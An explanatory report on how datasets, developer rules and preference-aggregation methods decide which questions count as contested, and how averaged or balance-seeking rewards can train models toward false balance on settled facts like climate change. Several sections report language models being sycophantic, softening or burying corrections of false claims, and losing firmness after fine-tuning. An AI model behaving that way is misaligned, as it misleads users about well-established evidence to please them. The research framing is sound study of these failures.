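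Their other collection came from ConflictingQA, a dataset that Wan, Wallace and Klein built for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) to study how language models respond to web pages that disagree. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write yes-or-no questions in categories such as climate change and oncology, aiming for questions with conflicting evidence online. A second model turned each question into opposite statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and the researchers searched Google for both. Two more models classified each page's answer, and the researchers kept the pages on which those two agreed. The version they used to test LLaMA-2 Chat has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

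In effect, this is the behavioural test applied to web pages. A question can qualify if people have published both answers, however weak the evidence for one of them. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) lists 18 questions from the dataset, including "Is Evolution a proven theory?" and whether water has been found on the Moon. Scientists have confirmed that there is water on the Moon. The word "proven" leaves a little room for argument, because scientists don't usually talk about proving a theory, but the evidence for evolution is overwhelming.

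The sources in the dataset can also have a stake in the answer. Wan and colleagues' main example asks whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. The passage for "no" is a news report that quotes two industry associations criticising a review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The passage also mentions that regulators have reviewed the evidence and approved aspartame, so that answer has support from outside the industry. But searching for opposing pages doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from research and how much from companies defending a product.

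Wan and colleagues wanted to know which pages influence a language model's answers, and pages that reject evolution can be useful for that. They did not claim that every question in ConflictingQA was open. The risk grows when other researchers reuse the questions for a different purpose. Balepur and colleagues drew 290 sets of documents from the dataset and scored summaries of them for balance. If one of those sets covered the evolution question, its summary would get the best fairness score by citing as many pages against evolution as for it.

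*ConflictScore* (2026) reuses the ConflictingQA dataset to test whether a method can identify overconfident claims when sources contradict each other. It attributes the dataset's conflicts to contentious questions and gives the example "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?" A firm yes to that question could well be overconfident, but a plain statement that evolution happened is not, even if many websites deny it. A loose inclusion rule can therefore affect later studies that need a stricter one.

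Triedman and Shmatikov use a stricter definition for their benchmark, which measures how far arguments change a model's answers. They define an issue as a question with two possible responses that are a matter of opinion, not objectively right or wrong. They took 107 issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that presents arguments on both sides of public debates. One is "Climate Change", on which all five models that answered the full set supported the same side every time. Their definition would include a question about climate policy but not one about the cause of the warming. A short topic name doesn't distinguish between the two, which is another reason to apply a test to the exact question.

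### When a language model writes the list

Researchers can also leave much of the selection to a language model. *From Constitutions to Control* used GPT-5.6 Sol to write its 2,000 questions on contested American issues. The prompt included 18 suggested broad subjects, such as climate and energy, elections and democracy, and healthcare and public health. It also included instructions to leave out questions that were mainly factual, based on obvious misinformation, or so extreme that almost everyone would answer them the same way.

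If the model followed these rules, none of the factual questions in the table would appear in the set. The carbon tax would qualify, since the prompt gives carbon taxes as an example of a suitable policy. But the model must decide for itself what is factual and what is misinformation. The prompt ends with a checklist for the model to use before it answers, with items such as the number of rows, duplicate questions and the balance between left-leaning and right-leaning wording. The checklist doesn't include checking that factual questions have been left out.

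The researchers then used part of the set to train three smaller models. They varied the reward for liberal and conservative arguments, picked the highest-scoring answers under each setting, and trained the models to imitate them. The models' political lean shifted as intended, and it also shifted on political topics left out of training. This makes it more plausible that contested labels on some questions would affect answers to others, although the experiment did not use contested labels.

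To measure political lean, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge whether liberals or conservatives would like an answer more. They converted its judgements to a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). They told it not to consider whether the answer was factually correct. That is reasonable for a question about school vouchers, but if a question about the cause of global warming got into such a set, an accurate answer could count as liberal because liberals are more likely to approve of it. A developer who wanted every score to be close to zero would then have a reason to make the answer less clear.

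A developer could instead ask a language model to apply the epistemic test by reading sources and judging whether they leave a question open. Some older models were poorly suited to this. Wan and colleagues showed several models two passages with opposite answers to a question and counted how often the models chose each passage's answer. Adding a line that said the text was about the question made the models much more likely to choose a passage's answer, while adding scientific references had little effect or made them less likely to choose it. LLaMA-2 Chat's 1-to-5 ratings of how convincing a passage was also had little to do with how often its answer was chosen.

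Triedman and Shmatikov found that a single argument could sometimes reverse a model's answer. When they gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it took the critical side every time. After they added one argument in favour, it did so only 6.7% of the time. In other cases, arguments had no effect.

These results are a limited guide to labelling. Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the passages provided, so the models could not draw on other knowledge to reject a weak source. The models in both studies are also old, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. A developer would still need to test a model on questions with known answers before letting it decide what is contested.

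### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that separate settled questions from contested ones. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to base answers to factual questions on evidence and to give other perspectives weight in proportion to the evidence for them. For example, it said a question about the shape of the earth doesn't call for a discussion of flat-earth theories. On moral questions, it wanted models to describe a range of views. OpenAI has revised the document since then, so the current text may differ.

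In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions but says this doesn't excuse false balance. It wants Claude to hold back its own opinion mainly where informed people disagree because they have different values or because the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the earth, Anthropic generally wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome the answer.

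Both companies therefore combine something like the political test with something like the epistemic one, and neither treats public disagreement as enough to make a question disputed. These are good rules, but the round earth is an easy example. It is little help with minimum wages, and even less with a question near the boundary between strong and decisive evidence. Someone who uses the rules to write training rewards will have to decide many such cases.

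*From Constitutions to Control* gives an example of that step, although it describes independent research, not Anthropic's own training. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 scoring items. They replaced an item for political balance with two items that score how fully an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, respectively. Other items cover accuracy and overstated certainty. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores, and the researchers estimated the initial weights by having language models rank answers using the constitution as a guide.

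An answer that plainly names humans as the cause of global warming should score well on accuracy but might score badly on presenting one political side's arguments. If developing both sides' arguments carries enough weight, the method could reward false balance even though Anthropic's written rule rejects it. The method's advantage is that a developer can see and change the weights, which is much harder with an ordinary reward model.

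Models' behaviour gives some indirect evidence of which questions developers treat as disputed. Triedman and Shmatikov asked models to choose a side without giving them any arguments. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, 76.7% on American socialism and 74.4% on reparations for slavery, but it always took a side on "Climate Change". Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained it to stay out of disputes like the first three.

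So far this looks like the political test, except that Claude Opus 4 also took a side every time on school vaccine mandates, a policy question. A person can accept that vaccines are safe and still oppose requiring them. The model's refusals may have depended more on how heated a topic was in American politics than on whether it involved values.

Companies also decide what is contested when they choose the questions for their political bias tests. Stray and colleagues describe the tests by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as proprietary and opaque, and complain that the companies don't rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "neutral". "Proprietary" is too strong for Anthropic, which released the prompts for its test in November 2025. The criticism of the definitions matters more here, because a test that scored models on treating both sides equally would penalise a correct answer about whether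 vaccines cause autism.

### Whether annotators' politics affect their labels

Even with a written rule, a developer may need people to apply it to thousands of questions, and those people's politics could influence the result. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested this for a related task. They asked people whether a sentence said that a political party was in favour of something, against it or took no stance. The experiment measured how annotators' ideology and political knowledge affected their interpretation of the sentence. Because annotators did not have to judge whether a claim was true, it did not measure the effects of their factual beliefs.

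The researchers recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. They randomly varied how clear the sentences were and whether they showed the party's name or just "X". In one clear American sentence, the Republicans said that immigration should be made more difficult, while in the vague version they said that many immigrants were crossing the border. To measure ideological distance, the researchers compared each participant's place on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 with the party's position.

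They scored the answers in two ways. Under the strict standard, "no stance" was the only correct answer to a vague sentence. The lenient standard also accepted some answers in which people inferred the party's position. The main results were mostly small:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of ideological distance on correct answers overall | No meaningful effect in either country; the Dutch estimate was 0.002 under the strict standard |
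| Vague sentences, Netherlands, strict standard | Correct answers rose from about 30% to 40% as distance from the party increased |
| Vague sentences, United States, lenient standard | Correct answers fell by about 5 percentage points as distance increased |
| Hiding the party's name in vague sentences | The share of people who read a stance into the sentence fell from 85% to 80% |

An estimate of 0.002 means that one more unit of ideological distance raised the chance of a correct answer by 0.2 percentage points. The researchers also tried other measures of ideology, including whether participants had voted for the party, and still found no overall bias. The American result for vague sentences is harder to interpret, because van der Velden and colleagues say in one place that it contradicts their prediction and in another that it agrees. Hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect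 of ideology in either country, and its effect on vague sentences needs to be replicated because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Participants' answers depended much more on how clear a sentence was than on ideology. They nearly always gave the expected answer to clear sentences, but they often read a position into vague ones. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that a team of annotators from one end of the political spectrum could produce biased labels. The concern is sensible, but their data support it only weakly.

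The likely lesson for developers is to give annotators a specific test. If the test is "Is this question contested?", annotators have to decide what "contested" means, much as they do with a vague sentence. "Do at least 90% of researchers who publish on this subject agree?" leaves less to interpretation, and the developer can check the answer. This lesson is inferred from a different task, and annotators' factual beliefs could matter more when the label depends on what is true. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism may sincerely think the evidence is divided, even after reading a precise definition. The experiment did not measure how often that would happen.

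Van der Velden and colleagues also distinguish between whether annotators agree and whether a correct answer exists. Annotators may agree because they share a background, and they may disagree because some are wrong or because a text allows several readings. A developer who labelled a question contested whenever annotators disagreed would present mistakes about vaccines as a legitimate dispute. If the developer labelled a question settled whenever they agreed, annotators with similar politics could turn their shared opinion about minimum wages into a reference answer.

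## When preference judgments produce both-sides answers

If a developer labels the cause of global warming as contested, raters' preferences determine which answers earn a reward. Raters who disagree about the cause will prefer different answers, so the developer needs a rule for combining their judgments into one score. Changing that rule can change whether a model learns to state the scientific finding or to present both sides, even if every rater's opinion stays the same.

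### Three ways to combine the same opinions

Suppose a model can give three answers when someone asks whether human activity is warming the climate. Answer A states the finding that it is. Answer B gives each side a paragraph and doesn't say which is right. Answer C denies the finding. The table shows invented approval ratings for each answer from two groups of raters.

| Answer | Approval from people who accept the finding | Approval from people who reject it |
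|---|---|---|
| A: states the finding | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B: gives both sides | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C: denies the finding | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Let $q$ be the share of raters who reject the finding. The developer could show raters two answers at a time and count votes. If everyone votes for the answer their own group approves of more, people who accept the finding rank the answers A, B, C and people who reject it rank them C, B, A. A then gets a share $1-q$ of the votes against either B or C, so it wins both comparisons if $q$ is below 50%. If $q$ is above 50%, C wins both of its comparisons. B never comes first, because the larger group always prefers another answer.

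The developer could instead average the approval scores over all raters:

$$\text{A: } 0.90(1-q) + 0.20q = 0.90 - 0.70q$$

$$\text{B: } 0.75(1-q) + 0.70q = 0.75 - 0.05q$$

A starts with higher approval than B but loses it much faster as $q$ grows. The two are equal when $0.15 = 0.65q$, or at about 23%. B then has the highest approval until $q$ reaches about 76%, where C overtakes it.

B does better here because averages reflect how strongly people feel. People who accept the finding approve of A only 0.15 more than B, while people who reject it approve of B 0.50 more than A. One person who rejects the finding therefore cancels out more than three who accept it, whereas in a pairwise vote each person would count once.

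Under maximum equal approval, the developer first removes any answer if another has higher approval in one group and no lower approval in the other, then picks the remaining answer that the two groups approve of most equally. No answer is removed here. The groups' approval differs by 0.70 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.80 for C, so B wins. Group size doesn't affect the result, so B would still win if only 1% of raters rejected the finding, even though its average approval would be 0.75 and A's would be 0.89.

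| Share who reject the finding | Winner by pairwise votes | Winner by average approval | Winner by maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | A | B |
| 30% | A | B | B |
| 60% | C | B | B |
| 80% | C | C | B |

The climate evidence is the same in every row. None of the three rules uses it, so A's wins under pairwise voting depend on most raters being right.

The 50% threshold for pairwise votes also depends on how people choose. Suppose the numbers in the first table are the shares of each group who approve of an answer, and a rater who approves of both answers, or of neither, flips a coin. If shares $a$ and $b$ of a group approve of the first and second answers, a rater in that group chooses the first with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$. People who accept the finding then choose A over B only 57.5% of the time, and those who reject it do so 25% of the time. B overtakes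 A when 23% of raters reject the finding, the same threshold as with averages. To know which threshold applies, a developer would have to find out how firmly raters hold their preferences, which a record of votes alone doesn't show.

A small lead in approval can be enough to change a model. At $q = 30\%$, B's average approval is 0.735 and A's is 0.69. Suppose a model writes eight answers of each kind and a reward model gives them those scores. The B answers are then 0.0225 above the group average and the A answers 0.0225 below. Group relative policy optimization usually divides these differences by the group's spread, which turns them into +1 and −1. The result would be the same if B's lead were ten times as large. Unless something else in training counteracts this, the model will keep moving towards B.

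### What a reward model learns from divided raters

Developers usually combine judgments without choosing a voting rule. They put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out which voting rule this is equivalent to. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In the climate example, the hidden context is whether the rater accepts the finding.

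They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and there are $n$ answers, the Borda count of $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

It measures how often an answer wins against the others on average, counting a comparison against itself as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the result describes the goal of training more than the behavior of a particular model.

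With firm preferences and $q = 30\%$, A wins 70% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count is $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.63$. B wins 30% of its comparisons with A and 70% with C, which gives it a Borda count of 0.50, and C's is 0.37. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the same votes puts A about 0.58 points above B and B about 0.58 above C. B's Borda count is 0.50 for every value of $q$, so with these three answers the reward model ranks A first when $q$ is below 50% and C first when $q$ is above 50%.

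This protection for A disappears easily, because a Borda count depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the dataset also contains answer D, a clumsy version of B. Everyone prefers B to D, but people who reject the finding prefer D to A, and people who accept it prefer D to C. With $q = 40\%$, A beats every other answer by 60% to 40%, and its Borda count is 0.575. B loses to A by the same margin, but it beats C 60% of the time and D every time, so its count is 0.625. The reward model would therefore score the both-sides answer highest even though most raters prefer the plain finding to every alternative. Adding D lowers the value of $q$ at which B overtakes A from 50% to 33%.

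Developers often sample several similar answers from the same model, so a dataset could plausibly contain one good both-sides answer and some weaker ones. Whether it has this effect would depend on which answers raters compare and how the reward model generalises from other prompts.

Raters can also gain by voting dishonestly, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out is a well-known weakness of the Borda count. In the three-answer example with $q = 40\%$, honest votes put A first. But people who reject the finding could pretend to like B more than C. B would then beat A by a Borda count of 0.63 to 0.57, giving these raters an answer they find acceptable instead of the one they like least. People who accept the finding could respond by pretending to like B least, which would put A back in front.

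Siththaranjan and colleagues are more worried about minorities who lose out because votes don't record how much an answer matters to each voter. In their invented example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps them slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. Averaging people's ratings of how useful each answer is would avoid this. In the climate example, averaging would help the both-sides answer. It makes sense to give weight to strong feelings when they reflect a need that other raters don't share, but not when they reflect a mistake about the evidence, and a rater's choice between two answers doesn't show which of these is behind it.

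They also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, 77% with only the harmlessness comparisons and 53% with both. The drop showed that the combined data contained a disagreement, even though the model had no information about which standard each rater had used.

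A developer could use this method to find answers that divide raters, but acting on the disagreement is harder. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest scoring an answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike. On the combined data, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 13.4% of cases with this scoring, compared with 25.1% with ordinary training. On the climate question, the same scoring would favour B, since A gets only 0.20 from the group that dislikes it most. The method treats a rater's mistake about the climate the same way as a concern about harm.

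### Maximum equal approval and the PARETO study

Stray and colleagues proposed maximum equal approval as a definition of political neutrality. For a given prompt, let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval that answer $y$ gets from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, $P$, if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is then

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} \lvert s_1(y) - s_2(y) \rvert$$

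The frontier is needed because two sides can agree that an answer is bad. An answer's scores can be equal at 0.20 and 0.20, but B would improve on it for both groups. Stray and colleagues also consider using the ratio of the two scores or maximising the lower one. If the frontier is continuous and crosses the line where the scores are equal, all three versions give the same point. They also all give B in the climate example.

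They leave out group size deliberately. They want an AI system that people on both sides will trust and keep using, and they argue that a rule that follows the majority would lose the minority's trust. This goal is reasonable for value questions, but on a factual question, ignoring group size would give a small group that rejects the evidence as much influence as everyone else combined.

Someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that divides the population into $k$ positions and guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of it. With four positions, a group would need 25% of the population to be guaranteed a place. Group size therefore matters again at the earlier stage of choosing sides, and the method would exclude the 1% in the climate example unless the developer allowed for 100 positions. It is also a version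 of the behavioural test, because a position qualifies by how many people hold it. A group just below the cut-off might get no say, even though a slightly larger one would get an equal say.

The result also depends on which answers are available. Suppose the developer adds an answer that states the finding and respectfully explains why some people doubt it. People who accept the finding give this answer 0.85, and people who reject it give it 0.72. Both groups prefer it to B, so B drops off the frontier and the accurate answer wins. But if people who reject the finding give it only 0.60, B stays on the frontier and wins again because its scores are closer together. An accurate answer can win under this rule if it is tactful enough that the people it contradicts rate it at least as highly as a both-sides answer.

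Stray and colleagues tested their definition with PARETO. For each of its 20 issues, they used 10 prompts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They collected eight answers to each of the 200 prompts. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one in favour, one against and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

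They recruited 7,434 people in the United States. Each person gave their own position on four issues, read one answer about each, and rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". That produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval:

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side | Share of issues on which it won |
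|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Approval of Grok's default answers was as even across the two sides as approval of the balanced answers, but the default answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced ones. On most issues, another answer did better than Grok's default with at least one side and no worse with the other.

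Balanced answers lowered approval only slightly, with each side rating them about 0.06 lower on average than answers that took its own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and moving police funding to social services, where liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any answer that included the other side. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". People rarely disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, they complained about false both-sidesism more often than people who disliked the default answers.

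The average gap between one-sided and balanced answers also depended on what people rated, and it was 2% or less when they judged whether an answer was fair. Asking raters about fairness would therefore make balanced answers look even more attractive to a developer. Asking about accuracy instead may not help much. Stray and colleagues found that responses to their rating questions correlated strongly, and they cite earlier research in which people's ratings of the accuracy, fairness and objectivity of news also tended to correlate. A rater who doesn't believe that humans are causing global warming is likely to rate the accurate answer lower on all three.

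### Why the result may not carry over to facts

PARETO covered only questions of value and policy. A balanced answer about whether to tax carbon can present both sides without saying anything false, so its only drawback may be a small drop in approval. But an answer in the same format about the cause of global warming would conclude that reasonable people disagree about something the evidence has settled. Participants in PARETO never had to choose between an answer they approved of and a correct one, so the approval scores can't show which they would have chosen.

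Stray and colleagues still expect their rule to push models towards factual answers. They argue that people will be less likely to approve of an answer that contains misleading arguments from the other side. They also think most real controversies involve values, and many disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe. They call the effect on accuracy a question for future research.

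The first argument seems right for errors that both sides can recognise, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, but weaker for the claim that divides them. People who reject the human cause of warming would object to an accurate paragraph about it as much as people who accept it would object to a misleading one. In PARETO, a participant called one of Claude's answers biased because it described the opposing view on birthright citizenship as hard to defend. An accurate answer about the climate requires that kind of judgment and may lose approval for it. The point about sources describes many arguments well, but two people who trust different sources about vaccines still disagree about something that research can answer.

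The same study would be fairly simple to run on settled questions. Researchers could apply PARETO's procedure to questions about the causes of warming or autism, adding an accurate, respectful answer to the eight. If people on both sides approved of that answer at least as much as they did of the balanced one, the rule would be much safer for factual questions than it appears from the invented numbers.

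### What models say about settled questions

Some recent studies measured how models handle factual questions without testing how the developers had combined raters' judgments. The most direct measurement of false balance, Cheon's *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), found very little. It gave three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, questions and myths about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Each came in four versions, with a user comment that was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The usual worry is that models are sycophantic (they tell users what they seem to want to hear) and would answer a sceptic by treating the science as one view among several.

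Across 135,000 single-reply answers, a model acting as judge gave scores for false balance close to the bottom of its scale at every level of user scepticism. Cheon then counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented two sides. On climate change, Llama's rate of assertive phrases rose from 0.066 to 0.185 when the user was strongly sceptical, while its rate of two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's answers became somewhat more assertive but softer in tone, and Mistral's barely changed. Counting phrases can confuse firm wording with a firm position, so Cheon also had an independent judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time.

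Other results were less reassuring. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths were slightly weaker when the user was sceptical, with the rate of assertive phrases falling by 0.050. Over five turns of growing pressure about the climate, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly, so its average assertiveness fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54. Cheon warns that the longer conversations covered only a modest number of questions.

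Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at best 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral may have seemed steady because it largely failed to register the user's doubt, and it did start to react when the pressure went on longer. All three models are small and fairly old, so the study is weak evidence about today's leading chatbots.

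A health audit found worse results, though not specifically for false balance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each. BMJ Open published the results in April 2026, but the researchers had queried the chatbots in February 2025, so the models are well out of date. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

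The raters looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but they also considered accuracy and completeness. BMJ Group doesn't give a separate figure for false balance, so the 49.6% doesn't measure false balance alone. The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, and they accept that this may have overstated how common such advice is. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. If political controversy were the main problem, they would probably have done worse on vaccines.

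Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on closed questions, which often had one correct answer. This fits the idea that models are more reliable when someone could write a reference answer, but the open-ended questions usually asked for a list, which gave the chatbots more chances to include something harmful.

A model can also identify a claim as false without making this clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements based on exam questions in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or papers. Of the answers to these indirect requests, 65.3% contained an objection. 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro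 the figure was 60.1%. The average answer was about 47 lines long, and only two or three of those lines contained any objection.

The researchers then showed some of these answers to 300 people and asked how accurate the false statements were. English speakers rated a statement inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after an answer that objected indirectly, compared with 46.7% after an explicit correction. The German figures were similar, but Chinese speakers' beliefs changed reliably only after answers that mixed agreement with an indirect objection. Education levels also differed between the language groups, so the comparison between countries is weak.

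The false statements covered subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which carry little political weight, so raters' politics probably don't explain the vagueness. But the study shows how a reader can miss the right answer even when the model gives it. Starting the models' answers with "Wait a minute" made them object more often, sometimes as often as when someone asked them directly. It also made some models challenge true statements more often.

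### Models that sound too certain

Models often don't give both-sides answers. *ConflictScore* tested GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B on 100 questions from ConflictingQA, giving them web pages that disagreed. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer barely changed this. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and to 50.2% with a stronger request.

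ConflictScore counts pages without weighing the evidence in them. Suppose six pages say that evolution happened and four deny it. The claim "evolution happened" gets a conflict ratio of 4/10, where lower is better. The claim "some sources accept evolution and others reject it" gets zero, because all ten pages support at least part of it. A developer who used the measure as a reward for this question would train the model to give the both-sides answer. The same reward could be useful for questions where the sources reflect real uncertainty or important exceptions. *ConflictScore* gives the example of a chatbot that recommended vaccination for everyone without mentioning people with severe allergies, and reports that telling a model about conflicts made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

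The form of the prompt also strongly affects how often models give balanced answers. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), researchers told models to answer yes or no, and the share of balanced answers ranged from 0 to 0.11, with most values at zero. The models were more likely to avoid a direct answer on abortion and LGBT rights. A study that asks for yes or no will therefore find few balanced answers, even if the same model might give many when asked for a discussion.

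### Whether preference training is the cause

None of these studies traces a model's behaviour to preference training. Cheon compared three finished models with different training histories, not versions of one model before and after preference training. The health audit covered commercial chatbots, and its researchers blamed other causes, including the forums and social media in the training data and the limited share of scientific papers that are free to read. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* says sycophancy "likely results" from giving priority to positive human feedback, but it doesn't test this explanation.

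Other parts of training could produce the same answers. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, suggest that models usually give mainstream answers to scientific questions because mainstream science dominates technical writing on the internet. If so, pretraining on that writing could make a model less prone to false balance before raters judge any of its answers. The model could also learn both-sides language from newspapers and encyclopaedias.

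Training on examples can weaken a model's corrections too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to imitate a small set of texts about food safety. On a scale of how firmly a model challenged users' false beliefs, the original scored 0.74. The version trained on pseudoscientific texts scored 0.10, and even the one trained on texts with a scientific slant fell to 0.58. The original corrected a user who said that a 5G mast was causing intrusive thoughts, while the version trained on scientific texts responded with sympathy. The reported explanation does not involve a reward model, so weak corrections alone are not evidence that raters caused them.

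In a direct test, researchers would train copies of one model on the same set of settled questions. They would train one copy with a verifier and the others on raters' judgments, varying only the share of raters who reject the finding and the rule for combining their judgments. If preference training causes false balance in the way the invented example suggests, copies trained on average approval should switch to both-sides answers when a smaller share of raters reject the finding than copies trained on firm pairwise votes would need, and the verifier-trained copy should not switch.

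## How Community Notes rewards agreement across political camps

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X that combines the judgments of people who disagree about politics. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. This method, called bridging, scores content by the approval it wins from people who usually disagree.

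A developer could use the same kind of score to train a model on questions labelled contested, and researchers have proposed something similar. Community Notes is a useful example of how such a score treats factual claims, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm. X, then called Twitter, started the system in 2021, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since introduced or tested their own versions.

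### From a proposed note to a published one

Suppose someone posts that recent global warming is natural. A volunteer proposes a note saying that human activity is the main cause, with a link to a source. Other volunteers can rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Everyone else still sees the post without the note.

New volunteers can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them after helping five notes reach a verdict (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*). A note needs at least five ratings before it can get a verdict, and a rater must have submitted at least ten before any of their ratings count (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The algorithm also removes raters whose judgments regularly depart from the group consensus.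 This keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it could also remove someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

The algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses. Notes marked "Helpful" appear under the post for everyone, while those marked "Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings" do not. The status can change until it becomes final, usually after two weeks, and people sometimes organise to change it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that lost its Helpful status after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote it down.

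### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm tries to predict every rating from a few numbers about the rater and the note. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r_{un}$ | The rating the formula predicts that user $u$ will give note $n$ |
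| $\mu$ | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| $i_u$ | How much more or less generous this user is than other raters |
| $i_n$ | The note's helpfulness score, which is the approval that the other terms don't explain |
| $f_u$ | The user's viewpoint, inferred from past ratings |
| $f_n$ | The viewpoint that the note appeals to |

The last two terms are multiplied together, so the predicted rating goes up when the user's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign and down when the signs differ. Users are never asked which party they support. The algorithm places them close together if they tend to like the same notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, say that the resulting positions align closely with political ideology, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right. Bertani and colleagues caution that the positions may also reflect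 other kinds of disagreement.

A simplified example shows what the formula does with a divisive fact. Let $\mu$ be 0.5, and let every rater be equally generous, so that $i_u$ is 0. There are two camps of equal size, one at $f_u = +1$ and the other at $f_u = -1$. Everyone in the first camp gives the climate note a 1, and everyone in the second gives it a 0. The formula fits these ratings exactly if

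$$1 = 0.5 + i_n + f_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 = 0.5 + i_n - f_n$$

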